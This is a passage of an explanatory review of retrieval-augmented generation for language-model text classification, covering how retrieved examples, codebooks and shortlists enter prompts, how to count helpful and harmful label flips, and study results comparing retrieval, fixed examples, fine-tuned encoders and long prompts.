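# Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Language Model Classification: What It Adds and Where It Misleads

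## How retrieved text enters a classification prompt

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a company sorts support tickets so that the right team answers them, and a political scientist sorts the sentences of party manifestos by policy area to count them. Older classifiers had to learn each task from many labelled texts. A large language model can attempt it from a prompt alone, which lists the categories, quotes the text and asks for one category name.

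Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before the model classifies an input. A search component called the retriever looks for related text in a stored collection, the retrieval library, and a program places the results in the prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method and its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia, mainly to answer questions. In classification, the model outputs only a label from a fixed list, so the output itself gives no sign of an error, whereas a reader might notice an odd claim in a wrong prose answer.

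Asking the model to explain its label is of limited help, because a plausible explanation may lead an expert to accept a wrong code. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, where they assign occupation codes to job descriptions for health research.

### Why category names are not enough

The label names in a prompt determine which answers are allowed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) treats label wording this way, as the vocabulary of permitted outputs. The names don't specify what belongs under each label, so the model has to guess from ordinary usage. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), on the coding of political events, uses the case of an Algerian activist who staged a 24-hour hunger strike in prison. PROTEST is the correct and reasonable label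 for the activist's action towards the security forces, but someone who knew only the word might expect a crowd in a street.

An organisation's own rules are harder to guess because it can set them however it likes. The platform policy in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) forbids users to open new accounts to get round a suspension, and it welcomes survivor stories and crisis-prevention material if they are appropriately labelled. Category names don't convey such exceptions, so they are spelled out in written definitions and rules, called the codebook or, in moderation, the policy.

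Some label sets are too long to handle comfortably in a prompt. ISCO-88, an international classification of occupations, has 390 groups at its most detailed level. *LabelMate* (2026), a system for labelling software issue reports, notes that a long list adds text to every request and makes models more likely to pick a label because of its position.

Retrieved text can also supply facts the model lacks. A model's knowledge stops changing when its training ends, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as things it cannot have learned. A model asked to mark a claim about yesterday's news as true or false can still answer "true" or "false" without having the news.

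### From library to label

Before any input arrives, someone chooses the texts for the library and divides them into units that make sense on their own. *Classification with Claude* (Doyle, 2024), a tutorial from the AI company Anthropic, uses 68 insurance tickets, each already labeled with one of ten categories. Langezaal and colleagues split the ISCO-88 index into 523 entries, one for each occupational group, each with the group's title, definition, tasks, example jobs and notes on similar jobs that belong elsewhere.

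A library of labelled texts must not contain the test texts, or the retriever will return the answers. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) classified three collections of political text, and removed every library text that also appeared in their test data. Outside research, much of a library's appeal is that its owner can edit it at any time. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a moderation system they built at Meta, in which adding an entry can change how the system treats similar inputs without retraining the model.

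An embedding model next converts each unit into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Searching by shared words takes less computation and handles proper names and identifiers well but, as Tang and colleagues point out, it cannot match two texts that express the same meaning in different words. For example, "I was charged twice" and "two payments left my card" have no words in common, but a good embedding model should still place them near each other.

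When an input arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the retriever compares the result with everything in the library. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For an input embedding **q** and a library embedding **d**,

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

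Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24, and each has length 5, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Langezaal and colleagues rank by straight-line distance instead, which gives the same order when all the embeddings have length one.

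Embedding similarity reflects whatever the embedding model encodes, mostly topic and phrasing, and the label may depend on something else. The main experiment in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) retrieved the five patients whose clinical notes had the highest cosine similarity to the new patient's. The researchers repeated it with a second embedding model and with a method based on word counts, in case a weak retriever explained the lack of benefit. On development data, the second model's embeddings carried more information about the outcome than the original's.

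The retriever keeps the k highest-ranked items. Doyle sets k at 5 and also discards anything with a similarity below 0.75, so the prompt for an unusual ticket may contain fewer than five retrieved items. Mishra and colleagues tried several values on development data and chose 8 for manifesto sentences, 10 for American news reports of protests and 20 for reports of political violence in Pakistan. Langezaal and colleagues retrieve 30 codebook entries, then have a language model reorder them and keep the best five.

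A program now assembles the prompt from the retrieved text and the input. The original design by Lewis and colleagues trained part of the retriever together with the language model. The default today, according to Tang and colleagues, is to leave the model unchanged and paste the retrieved text beside the input. Mishra and colleagues put the category information first, followed by any context, the retrieved examples from most to least similar, the text to classify, and an instruction to return only a label. The order matters because models have known position biases. Langezaal and colleagues list several, including a tendency to give too much weight to the beginning and end of a prompt and neglect the middle.

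The model returns text, and the program has to extract one label from it. Mishra and colleagues match the answer against the list of valid labels and count anything else as invalid. When they gave Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model from late 2023, retrieved manifesto sentences but no list of categories, about 16% of its answers were invalid. When the prompt also included codebook entries, 3 to 4% were. Doyle begins the model's reply with an opening tag and cuts it off at the closing tag, which leaves room for little except a label. A program can also restrict the model to valid labels. This eliminates invalid answers, but those are the only errors anyone could detect from the output alone.

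### Four kinds of retrieved material

The pipeline is much the same whatever the library holds, but the contents determine what the model could learn from it.

A retrieved labelled example serves as a demonstration in the prompt. It shows how people labelled a similar text, including labelling habits that nobody wrote down. It also passes on their inconsistencies. Mishra and colleagues found forty identical training texts with conflicting labels in the protest reports they used.

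Codebook entries define the categories and, most importantly, the boundaries between neighbouring ones. ISCO-88 has one code for bookkeepers and another for accounting and bookkeeping clerks. Langezaal and colleagues observe that the tasks listed under the two are very similar and that the difference is the level of skill, which job descriptions often leave out, so a coder needs a rule to choose between them. Similarity search helps little here because the two entries are almost the same. *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026) notes that each definition describes only one label, so its method also has a large model write separate rules for pairs of labels that are easy to confuse.

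A shortlist narrows the model's choice to a subset of the possible labels, without explaining what the labels mean. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) builds one from the label descriptions nearest to the document, while *LabelMate* collects the labels of the most similar past reports. Either way, retrieval partly determines the classification, because the model cannot choose a label that is missing from the shortlist.

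Retrieved evidence supplies facts about the input. Lewis and colleagues tested this use of retrieval on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, with a library of 21 million 100-word passages. They assigned a single token, the unit of text a model produces at one step, to each of the three possible verdicts (supports, refutes, not enough information). Unlike a demonstration, a Wikipedia passage has no label, so the model has to infer the verdict from the text.

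Real prompts often combine these kinds of text. The fullest prompt in *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (2026) includes a retrieved set of allowed patent classes and a few labelled patents. Combining them is harmless as long as everything in the prompt supports the same label.

### A double charge

The following example is invented. A subscription company sorts its support messages into Billing, Cancellation and Technical, and a customer writes: "I cancelled last month and was charged twice". The retriever finds five past tickets with similarities of 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.78. Their labels, in that order, are Cancellation, Cancellation, Billing, Cancellation and Billing. The program adds the company's codebook and sends this prompt:

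```
Sort the support message into one of these categories.

Billing covers payments, invoices and refunds, including double charges. Cancellation covers ending a subscription and access after it ends. Technical covers faults in the app or the website.

Past messages and their categories:
"I cancelled last month. When does my access end?" - Cancellation
"I cancelled last month but still get your emails" - Cancellation
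"I was charged twice in March" - Billing
"How do I cancel before next month?" - Cancellation
"Two payments left my card for one month" - Billing

Message: "I cancelled last month and was charged twice"

Answer with the name of one category and nothing else.
```

The correct label under the company's rule is Billing, but the retrieved tickets favour Cancellation. A direct nearest-neighbour vote can measure by how much without a language model. It gives the input the most common label among its retrieved examples, which here is Cancellation, by 3 to 2. Cancellation also wins when each ticket is weighted by its similarity, with a total of 2.50 against 1.59 for Billing, and it wins the unweighted vote at every value of k from 1 to 5.

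The vote is wrong because the search gave the highest ranks to tickets that share the message's opening words. The message mentions both a cancellation and a double charge, but none of those five tickets mentions both, so none is a true precedent.

Given this prompt, the language model may apply the rule about double charges and answer Billing, or it may choose the majority label or the label at the top of the list and answer Cancellation. Anthropic's customer guide, *Define whether to use Claude for ticket routing*, recommends the company's models for classes defined by conditions rather than examples, which suggests they would apply the rule. However, this is a vendor's account of its own product, and models differ.

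Mishra and colleagues print a real prompt that produced a wrong label. The sentence to classify, from the manifesto of a Welsh party, was "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit", and the human label was MARKET_REGULATION. The prompt held 30 codebook entries, with the right one in sixth place, and eight labelled sentences, of which the fourth had the right label. Mistral-7B returned ECONOMIC_GROWTH_POSITIVE, the label of the nearest sentence. A vote among the eight sentences' labels would also have failed, because two labels tie with two sentences each and the tie-break by similarity gives EQUALITY_POSITIVE. The model may have copied the nearest sentence's label, but economic growth is also a reasonable first guess for a sentence that opens with the economy improving, and one case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

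Correct answers are ambiguous in the same way. If the five past tickets had all been Billing, a model that applied the rule and a model that ignored it would have given the same label, so their accuracy would not distinguish them. The vote is therefore a useful baseline. When it scores as well as the language model on the same retrieved examples, the model has added little to the search. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Beyond the Vote*, using tabular data rather than text. For each input, they also record the share of neighbours with the majority label, which they call label consensus (3/5 in the double-charge example).

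### Measuring the effect

The hit rate is the share of inputs for which the retrieved items include the right label or the evidence needed, so it measures only the search. The double-charge message is a hit at k = 5, because two of the five tickets are Billing, but a miss at k = 2. An average hit rate can hide a lower rate for rare categories. Among the manifesto sentences of Mishra and colleagues, the right label appeared in the neighbourhood for 84% of development sentences, but for only 66% of those in the rarest third of categories. A hit also does not guarantee a correct label, as the Plaid Cymru sentence shows.

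Measuring how retrieval affects an answer requires the same model's answer without it. Suppose the correct label is Billing. If the model answers Billing when given only the three category names, but switches to Cancellation once the past tickets are in the prompt, that is a harmful flip. If it starts with Cancellation and the retrieved rule moves it to Billing, the flip is helpful. The change in accuracy is the number of helpful flips minus the number of harmful ones, divided by the number of inputs. Twelve helpful and five harmful flips in 100 tickets raise accuracy by seven percentage points, and so do seven helpful flips and no harmful ones. Retrieval often does raise accuracy, but the reported gain doesn't show how many correct labels it changed to wrong ones. Wang and colleagues keep a similar count but start from the neighbour vote, counting how often the language model corrects it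 and how often it overrules a vote that was right.

Accuracy also treats all categories alike, which is why many studies report precision, recall and F1 for each one. Precision is the share of a category's assigned labels that are right. Recall is the share of its true cases that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

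Suppose the double-charge message belongs to a test set of five true Billing messages and five true Cancellation messages. The classifier assigns Billing to four messages, three of them correctly, and misses two Billing messages, including the double charge. Precision for Billing is 3/4 and recall is 3/5, so F1 is 0.67. If a helpful flip corrects only the double charge, the classifier assigns Billing to five messages, four of them correctly, and precision, recall and F1 for Billing all rise to 0.80. Precision for Cancellation also rises, from 4/6 to 4/5, because the double charge is no longer wrongly assigned to it.

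Researchers average F1 over the categories to get one figure for a whole task. Macro-F1 weights every category equally, while weighted F1 weights each by its number of true cases, so a method that neglects rare categories can score well on weighted F1 and poorly on macro-F1. Precision can be misleading when a category is rarely assigned. In Doyle's test without retrieval, General Inquiries has a recall of 0.00 because the model never used that label, yet its precision is 1.00 because the software sets precision to that value when a label is never assigned.

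Under all of these measures, a label is right if it matches the one human coders gave. For occupations, Langezaal and colleagues cite agreement rates between coders of 44% to 89%, so some of the errors counted against a model are cases where two trained people would also have disagreed.

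## Comparisons of the same model with and without retrieval

The most direct way to test retrieval is to run one model twice on the same inputs, with and without retrieved text in the prompt. Using the same inputs ensures that neither run gets an easier set. If an input gets different labels in the two runs, the cause is either the retrieved text or chance variation in the model's output. Researchers reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero.

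Let B be the number of harmful flips (right without retrieval, wrong with it) and C the number of helpful flips (the reverse). A change of one percentage point in accuracy can come from a few flips or from hundreds that nearly cancel out. B and C together still undercount the labels that retrieval changed, because they leave out inputs that moved from one wrong label to another.

### McNemar's test

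Some flips would occur even if retrieval were useless, so a researcher needs to know whether the helpful ones outnumber the harmful ones by more than chance would allow. McNemar's test starts from the assumption that retrieval has no net effect. Each flip is then as likely to be harmful as helpful, like the toss of a coin, and the number of harmful flips has a mean of (B + C)/2 and a variance of (B + C)/4. The test statistic is the squared distance of B from that mean, divided by the variance:

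$$\chi^2=\frac{\left(B-\frac{B+C}{2}\right)^2}{\frac{B+C}{4}}=\frac{(B-C)^2}{B+C}$$

If retrieval has no net effect, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about once in 20 tests and 10.83 about once in 1,000. Twelve helpful and five harmful flips raise accuracy as much as seven helpful flips alone, but the statistic is 49/17 = 2.9 with the harmful flips and 49/7 = 7.0 without them, so only the gain without harmful flips passes the usual threshold. (With so few flips the formula is a rough approximation. An exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities leads to the same conclusion here.)

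A low statistic means that retrieval's harm and help were too close to tell apart, not that retrieval had no effect. The test also gives every flip the same weight, whether it concerns a misrouted invoice or a missed report of child abuse.

### Six models on mental-health messages

The most detailed flip counts come from a chatbot company. Gupta, Surolia and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*, tested six models from 2025 on messages to Wysa, a commercial chatbot that offers mental-health support. Wysa classifies messages partly so that it can direct users at risk to helplines. The test had seven labels: illegal activity, harm towards others, abuse towards a child, panic attack, trauma, prompt injection (an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions) and no risk. Therapists at the company labelled the messages, some of them from anonymised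 conversations and the rest synthetic texts modelled on real ones. The researchers removed near-duplicates, set part of the labelled collection aside as the retrieval library, and ran each model with and without retrieval at temperature zero. The paired results cover 1,680 cases:

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
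| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.3% | 72.7% | 535 | 124 | 256.3 |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 79.2% | 212 | 81 | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 82.6% | 184 | 76 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 77.0% | 172 | 189 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | 82.0% | 154 | 88 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.5% | 80.1% | 114 | 87 | 3.6 |

Four models clearly improved with retrieval. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, gained the most, and its gain is too large to be explained by chance (test statistic of 256). But even for this model, retrieval led to wrong answers on 124 (15%) of the 811 items it had labeled correctly on its own.

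Retrieval did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy (statistic of 0.8), but it changed 361 of the model's answers, more than one in five, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Claude Sonnet 4 is a useful comparison because it started from nearly the same accuracy. Retrieval corrected 46% of each model's errors, but it also spoiled 14% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct labels, against 6% of Claude Sonnet 4's. So Gemini 2.5 Pro did use the retrieved examples, but they also led it to change too many correct answers for its accuracy to improve.

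Many of those lost answers were on harmless messages. With retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall on "no risk" fell from 90.1% to 75.2%, so it flagged about 25% of harmless messages as some kind of risk, up from about 10%. (The printed F1 scores for this class also fall, but they don't follow from the printed precision and recall.) On panic attacks, its recall rose from 56.3% to 86.1% while its precision fell from 90.7% to 63.5%. Those figures imply that for every 100 real panic attacks, the model caught about 30 more and raised about 44 more false alarms. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text may have misled the model or that the model may have read too much into harmless messages, but they did not test either explanation.

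A rise in precision can also hide an increase in false alarms. Without retrieval, GPT-4.1 nano recognised four of the 148 child-abuse messages and labelled nearly all the others "no risk". With retrieval, it recognised 74, and its precision on that label rose from 66.7% to 79.6%. These figures imply that it used the label six times without retrieval and 93 times with it, so false alarms rose from two to 19. Few people would refuse 70 more correct detections in exchange for 17 more false alarms, but the model still missed half of the child-abuse messages.

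Gupta and colleagues defend the extra alarms by arguing that a false alarm directs someone to a helpline they don't need, while a missed crisis gets no escalation. That argument is fair for this chatbot, but it wouldn't carry over to a moderation system that suspends an account whenever the classifier flags a message.

Retrieval also brought the models' answers closer together. GPT-4.1 nano gave the same label as Claude Sonnet 4 on 60.6% of the messages without retrieval and on 75.1% with it. Some of this increase is expected, since two models that are both right more often will also agree more often. But the models also drew on the same library, and a misleading example can push several of them towards the same wrong label. If an operator runs three models and trusts a label when all three agree, retrieval makes that agreement weaker evidence than it looks. The published figures do not show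 how often the agreeing models were wrong together.

All five researchers work for Wysa, so they had an interest in a good result, although they published the harmful flips and the model that did not gain. In some ways the design matters more than the affiliation. The same clinical team labelled the library and the test messages, so the retrieved examples reflect the same labelling habits as the test labels. This suits a company that wants a classifier to apply its own rules, but clinicians elsewhere might label the messages differently. The researchers also kept only dialogues that triggered the retrieval step and switched off the chatbot's other safety layers, such as its rule-based filters. The figures therefore describe one component on selected messages, not the accuracy of the chatbot in use.

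### A large gain on 68 tickets

The Anthropic tutorial by Doyle, which sorts insurance tickets into ten categories, reports a gain almost as large as GPT-4.1 nano's, but on a far smaller test. The tutorial dates from May 2024, but its printed results come from a later small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. With only the category definitions in the prompt, the model labelled 50 of 68 tickets correctly (74%). With up to five retrieved tickets added, it labelled 64 correctly (94%). When also told to write out its reasoning before answering, it labelled 66 correctly (97%).

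The tutorial does not report the number of flips, but its results for each category limit how many there could have been. A harmful flip can occur only in a category where the model got at least one ticket right without retrieval and at least one wrong with it. Only Billing Inquiries meets both conditions, with three of its six tickets right without retrieval and four right with it. Because two of its tickets were wrong with retrieval, there were at most two harmful flips, against 14 to 16 helpful ones. The McNemar statistic is therefore at least 14²/18 = 10.9, so retrieval almost certainly helped on these tickets.

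Five of the 14 extra correct labels belong to General Inquiries, which the model never used without retrieval. The category's definition includes questions that "don't fit neatly into other categories", which leaves a lot to the reader's judgment, and past examples show which questions counted as General Inquiries.

The apparent benefit of written reasoning is much less certain. Doyle ran the same three prompts again with a separate testing tool, and at temperature zero they scored 48, 64 and 65. The plain prompt's score changed by two tickets between runs, as much as the reasoning step had seemed to add. Retrieval may also help less on real tickets. An older model, Claude 3 Opus, generated the data, and texts from a single model are probably more alike than messages from thousands of customers, which makes a close match easier to find. Doyle recommends hundreds or thousands of test examples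 for a system in production.

### Whether stronger models gain less

In the Wysa results, the weakest model gained most and the strongest gained little. This is partly because a stronger model has fewer errors to correct. But retrieval also corrected a smaller share of the stronger model's errors, 31% for GPT-5 mini compared with 62% for GPT-4.1 nano. Gupta and colleagues infer that larger models already contain much of the information in the examples. Still, a model's accuracy without retrieval is a poor predictor of its gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro started within 0.2 points of each other, but one gained 3.9 points and the other lost 1.0.

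Retrieved evidence produces a similarly uneven pattern. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RAL2M*, studied customer-service systems that may give only approved answers. The system finds the stored question and answer closest to a user's query, and a language model judges whether they match. Every prompt included the stored pair, and the researchers compared accuracy with and without a supporting passage from a document collection. They used five small open models from 2023 and 2024:

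| Model | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 48.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 42.9% | 43.3% |

Qwen, the most accurate model without the passage, was the only one to lose accuracy. This fits the idea that stronger models benefit less, but Mistral, the least accurate, gained only 0.4 points. Hong and colleagues attribute Qwen's loss to longer prompts and peripheral information. They report only totals, so Qwen's drop of 2.8 points could mean that in every 1,000 queries, 28 correct classifications became wrong and no wrong ones became correct, or that 200 became wrong and 172 became correct. The queries were also simulated. A language model rewrote known questions, either keeping their meaning or changing it slightly, and human annotators filtered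 the results.

A model can also be too weak to use what the search finds. In a pilot test with 200 questions, *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that retrieval lowered the share of exactly correct answers for all four models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. The score of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 14.5% to 3.5%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 16.5% to 14.0%. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested several models, including larger ones, on 250 questions about fusion research. Retrieval raised the mean score of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, from 34.7 to 48.5 but did not significantly improve GPT-5.4's. The models in both studies had to compose answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about assigning labels. They suggest that retrieval helps when a model lacks the information and is able to use it.

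Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no test comparing how well that year's frontier models label text with and without retrieval. The closest study, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), tested numerical prediction instead. Models predicted the results of language-model training runs, with or without the records of similar past runs from a library of 1,726. Claude Opus 5's typical error with retrieval was 0.58 times its error without it, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the ratio was 0.61. GPT-5.6 Sol's error barely changed when the past runs were chosen at random or retrieved from a library of only 17. Strong models evidently still gain when a library holds relevant facts that they could not have known. An organisation's private labelling rules may be such facts, but strong models surely already know the difference between a happy review and an angry one.

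The same experiment shows that the contents of a library can easily make a method look better than it is. With a search by shared words, GPT-5.6 Sol's error ratio was 0.58, but it fell to 0.19 when the search could return runs from the same family as the run in question. A classification test can also overstate accuracy if its library contains texts closely related to the test texts.

I also found no measurements on live traffic. The Wysa and Amazon studies below both use stored messages, which can't show how accuracy changes as customers raise new problems and the library ages, or how staff respond as false alarms accumulate.

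### Fixed examples

When the library holds labelled texts, turning retrieval on both adds examples to the prompt and selects ones that resemble the input. Even examples unlike the input might help, because they show how an organisation uses its labels. In experiments on political text, Mishra and colleagues separate the two effects by altering the examples. A simpler control is to put the same examples into every prompt.

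Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *REIC*, included this control when they tested ways to identify what Amazon's customers want from customer service. One part of the business, which handles orders from third-party sellers, has about 70 possible combinations of labels. The other, which handles Amazon's own devices and digital products, has more than 800. The researchers tested each method on 5,364 stored queries:

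| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with definitions only | 0.227 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 20 fixed examples | 0.329 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieved examples | 0.419 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 0.516 |
| REIC: Mistral-7B, trained on the task, with retrieved examples | 0.572 |

Retrieval raised the F1 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, by 0.192 over the definitions alone. Fixed examples produced slightly more than half of that gain, even though 20 examples can't illustrate all of the more than 800 combinations of labels.

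Retrieval's advantage can disappear when the prompt without retrieval includes one fixed example for every label. *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* reports this comparison on Banking77, a public collection of bank customers' queries with 77 labels. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, scored 68.8% with label names only, 74.8% with one fixed example per label and 75.3% with retrieved examples. Ministral-3-3B, another small model, scored 61.2%, 71.6% and 70.3%, so it did slightly better with fixed examples than with retrieved ones. Prompts with retrieved examples were shorter, averaging 1,200 tokens across three public datasets, compared with 4,700 for prompts with one example per label.

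The small models in that test still scored well below GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 86.0% on Banking77 without retrieval. GPT-5.6 Sol was also expensive to run, at about $4.11 per 1,000 queries. For a company with a modest budget, the practical alternative to retrieval may be using a larger model only on difficult inputs, although this comparison does not test that.

Fixed examples, like retrieved ones, help some models more than others. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1 to 3%. They often improved the scores of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, by more than 10%, but lowered its score by about 4% on one task with simple prompts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two research ideas would turn out better. Three fixed examples changed its accuracy by less than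 one point at each of three reasoning settings, and models trained on thousands of such pairs were still more accurate.

Fixed examples can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 154 contract clauses, some of which contain a promise not to sue. With a standard prompt that included worked examples, the model answered "yes" to 98.7% of the clauses and got 83 right. With only the rule, the clause and a yes-or-no question, it got 143 right. The two prompts differ in format as well as in the examples, so the examples may not be the whole cause. But if a researcher had used the first prompt as the baseline, almost any retrieval method would have looked like a large improvement. A fair comparison also needs a baseline without examples.

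### Fine-tuned classifiers

An organisation with enough labelled texts for a retrieval library could use them to train a classifier instead. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on labelled examples, so that it learns how the labels are applied and the prompt no longer has to include this information. The usual choice is an encoder such as RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that turns a text into numbers, which a final layer uses to pick a label. It runs quickly and cheaply, but it has to be trained again when the categories change.

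Zhang and colleagues found that RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 52,499 labelled queries, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval by nearly 0.1 in F1. The best method, REIC, gave a fine-tuned Mistral model the same retrieved examples that Claude received, and its F1 was 0.153 higher than Claude's.

The advantage did not extend to unfamiliar labels. The researchers also trained REIC only on queries about third-party sellers and tested it on the device and digital business. Its accuracy there was 28.3%, compared with 30.8% for Claude with fixed examples and 38.9% for Claude with retrieved ones. Zhang and colleagues say REIC still outperforms fixed examples, but that is true only of an overall average that includes the business it was trained on. When a company adds a product line, a general model with a few new examples in its retrieval library may work better until there is enough labeled data for more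 training.

Results with models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet are mixed. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public benchmarks, including film reviews and news topics. The encoders matched or exceeded the prompted models and were cheaper and faster. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) found the opposite on a subtler task, classifying the emotions in app reviews. Gemini 3.5 Flash with fixed examples reached a macro-F1 of 0.642, above every fine-tuned encoder, but prompted models took between ten and a thousand times as long.

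The broadest comparison covers 46 test sets from 23 published papers. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced each paper's own method with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every permitted answer. With a prompt and no examples, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 test sets, including only four of the 38 where the original method had learned from the paper's own labels. The most common reason Jev fell short, in 18 of 34 cases by the researchers' assessment, was a labelling convention that is not clear from the label's name. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups, while Jev applied the label literally.

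A labelled example can convey a convention like that, so retrieval might close much of the gap. Šuppa and Kopčan partially tested this on 13 tasks, giving each method 500 training labels and a further set for choosing between versions. They then measured how much of the gap between Jev's plain prompt and the original method each one closed. Fine-tuned encoders closed a median of 59%, an automatic search for better questions to put to Jev closed 72%, and fine-tuning a much larger open model, Qwen3.8-27B, closed 97%. The search could add eight similar labelled examples to each prompt, and in one full run the winning questions used that option on six of the 13 tasks. Retrieved examples were therefore worth including on about half of the tasks, but usually alongside other changes to the prompt, so their share of the gain can't be isolated. The researchers deliberately picked many hard cases,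 so these proportions may not hold for ordinary classification.

Fine-tuning depends heavily on good labels. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Gupta, Giri and Talur, 2026) sorted products from an online shop into 351 categories. Its method gave Qwen3-32B a retrieved set of candidate categories and written rules for telling similar ones apart. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the full clean data, reached a macro-F1 of 81.7, against 76.7 for the retrieval method. With 20% of the training labels changed, RoBERTa's score fell to 61.0 and the retrieval method's to 72.1. With a tenth of the data, about three examples per category, the scores were 31.8 and 70.2. Some of that resilience must come from the large model's general knowledge of products and from the written rules, so retrieval explains only part of it.

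### Putting all the examples in the prompt

If a prompt can hold the whole labelled collection, the search step may be unnecessary. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five classification datasets, mainly with models of about 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. It compared random examples with retrieved ones as the number in the prompt grew, using 250 test texts per dataset. With the version of Llama 2 that accepts 80,000 tokens, going from 10 random examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points.

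Retrieval's advantage over random selection shrank as the prompt included more examples. On Banking77, where retrieval helped most, retrieving examples by shared words beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt and by 4.9 points with 1,500. The 51.5-point gap is less surprising given that a single random example illustrates only one of 77 labels, while the retriever picks its example from a training set of about 10,000. In the longest prompts, random selection scored at most five points below retrieval on any dataset.

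A company might accept that loss to avoid running a search for each message. A fixed set of examples can be processed once and the intermediate results stored, whereas retrieved examples must be processed each time because they differ for every input. The saving is partial because the model must still relate each new message to the entire set. Bertsch and colleagues note that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when running costs matter most. In their tests, fine-tuning generally needed more data than prompting to do well, but on most datasets the highest accuracy came from full fine-tuning on far more examples than a prompt could hold.

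The order of examples also matters in long prompts. Shuffling the examples changed fewer than half as many predicted labels with 1,000 examples as with 10, but grouping them by label cut accuracy by 25.7 points in a prompt with 1,169 examples.

Bertsch and colleagues suspect that a model given a long prompt does something much like a search for the examples most relevant to the input. It would do this through attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of a prompt influences the next token. When they prevented distant examples from influencing one another but let the input draw on all of them, accuracy stayed nearly the same, which supports this explanation. If they are right, a long prompt moves the retrieval step inside the model, where nobody can inspect the list of results.

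That would also explain why long prompts suit some tasks better than others. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested 12 models and distinguished tasks where the most similar examples are enough from tasks that require understanding all the examples. The best models did well with up to 64,000 tokens of examples on the first kind of task, but many models had already deteriorated at 16,000 tokens on the second. A retriever that returns ten neighbours would not help with the second kind either, because it leaves out examples that the model needs to find the pattern.

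## Benchmarks in which retrieval shortlists the labels

A prompt can hold an example of each of Banking77's 77 labels, but hospitals choose from far longer lists of codes. ICD-10-CM, the American edition of the International Classification of Diseases, has over 70,000 codes (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *KREL*). If each code and its title took ten tokens, the list alone would take up over 700,000 tokens of every prompt.

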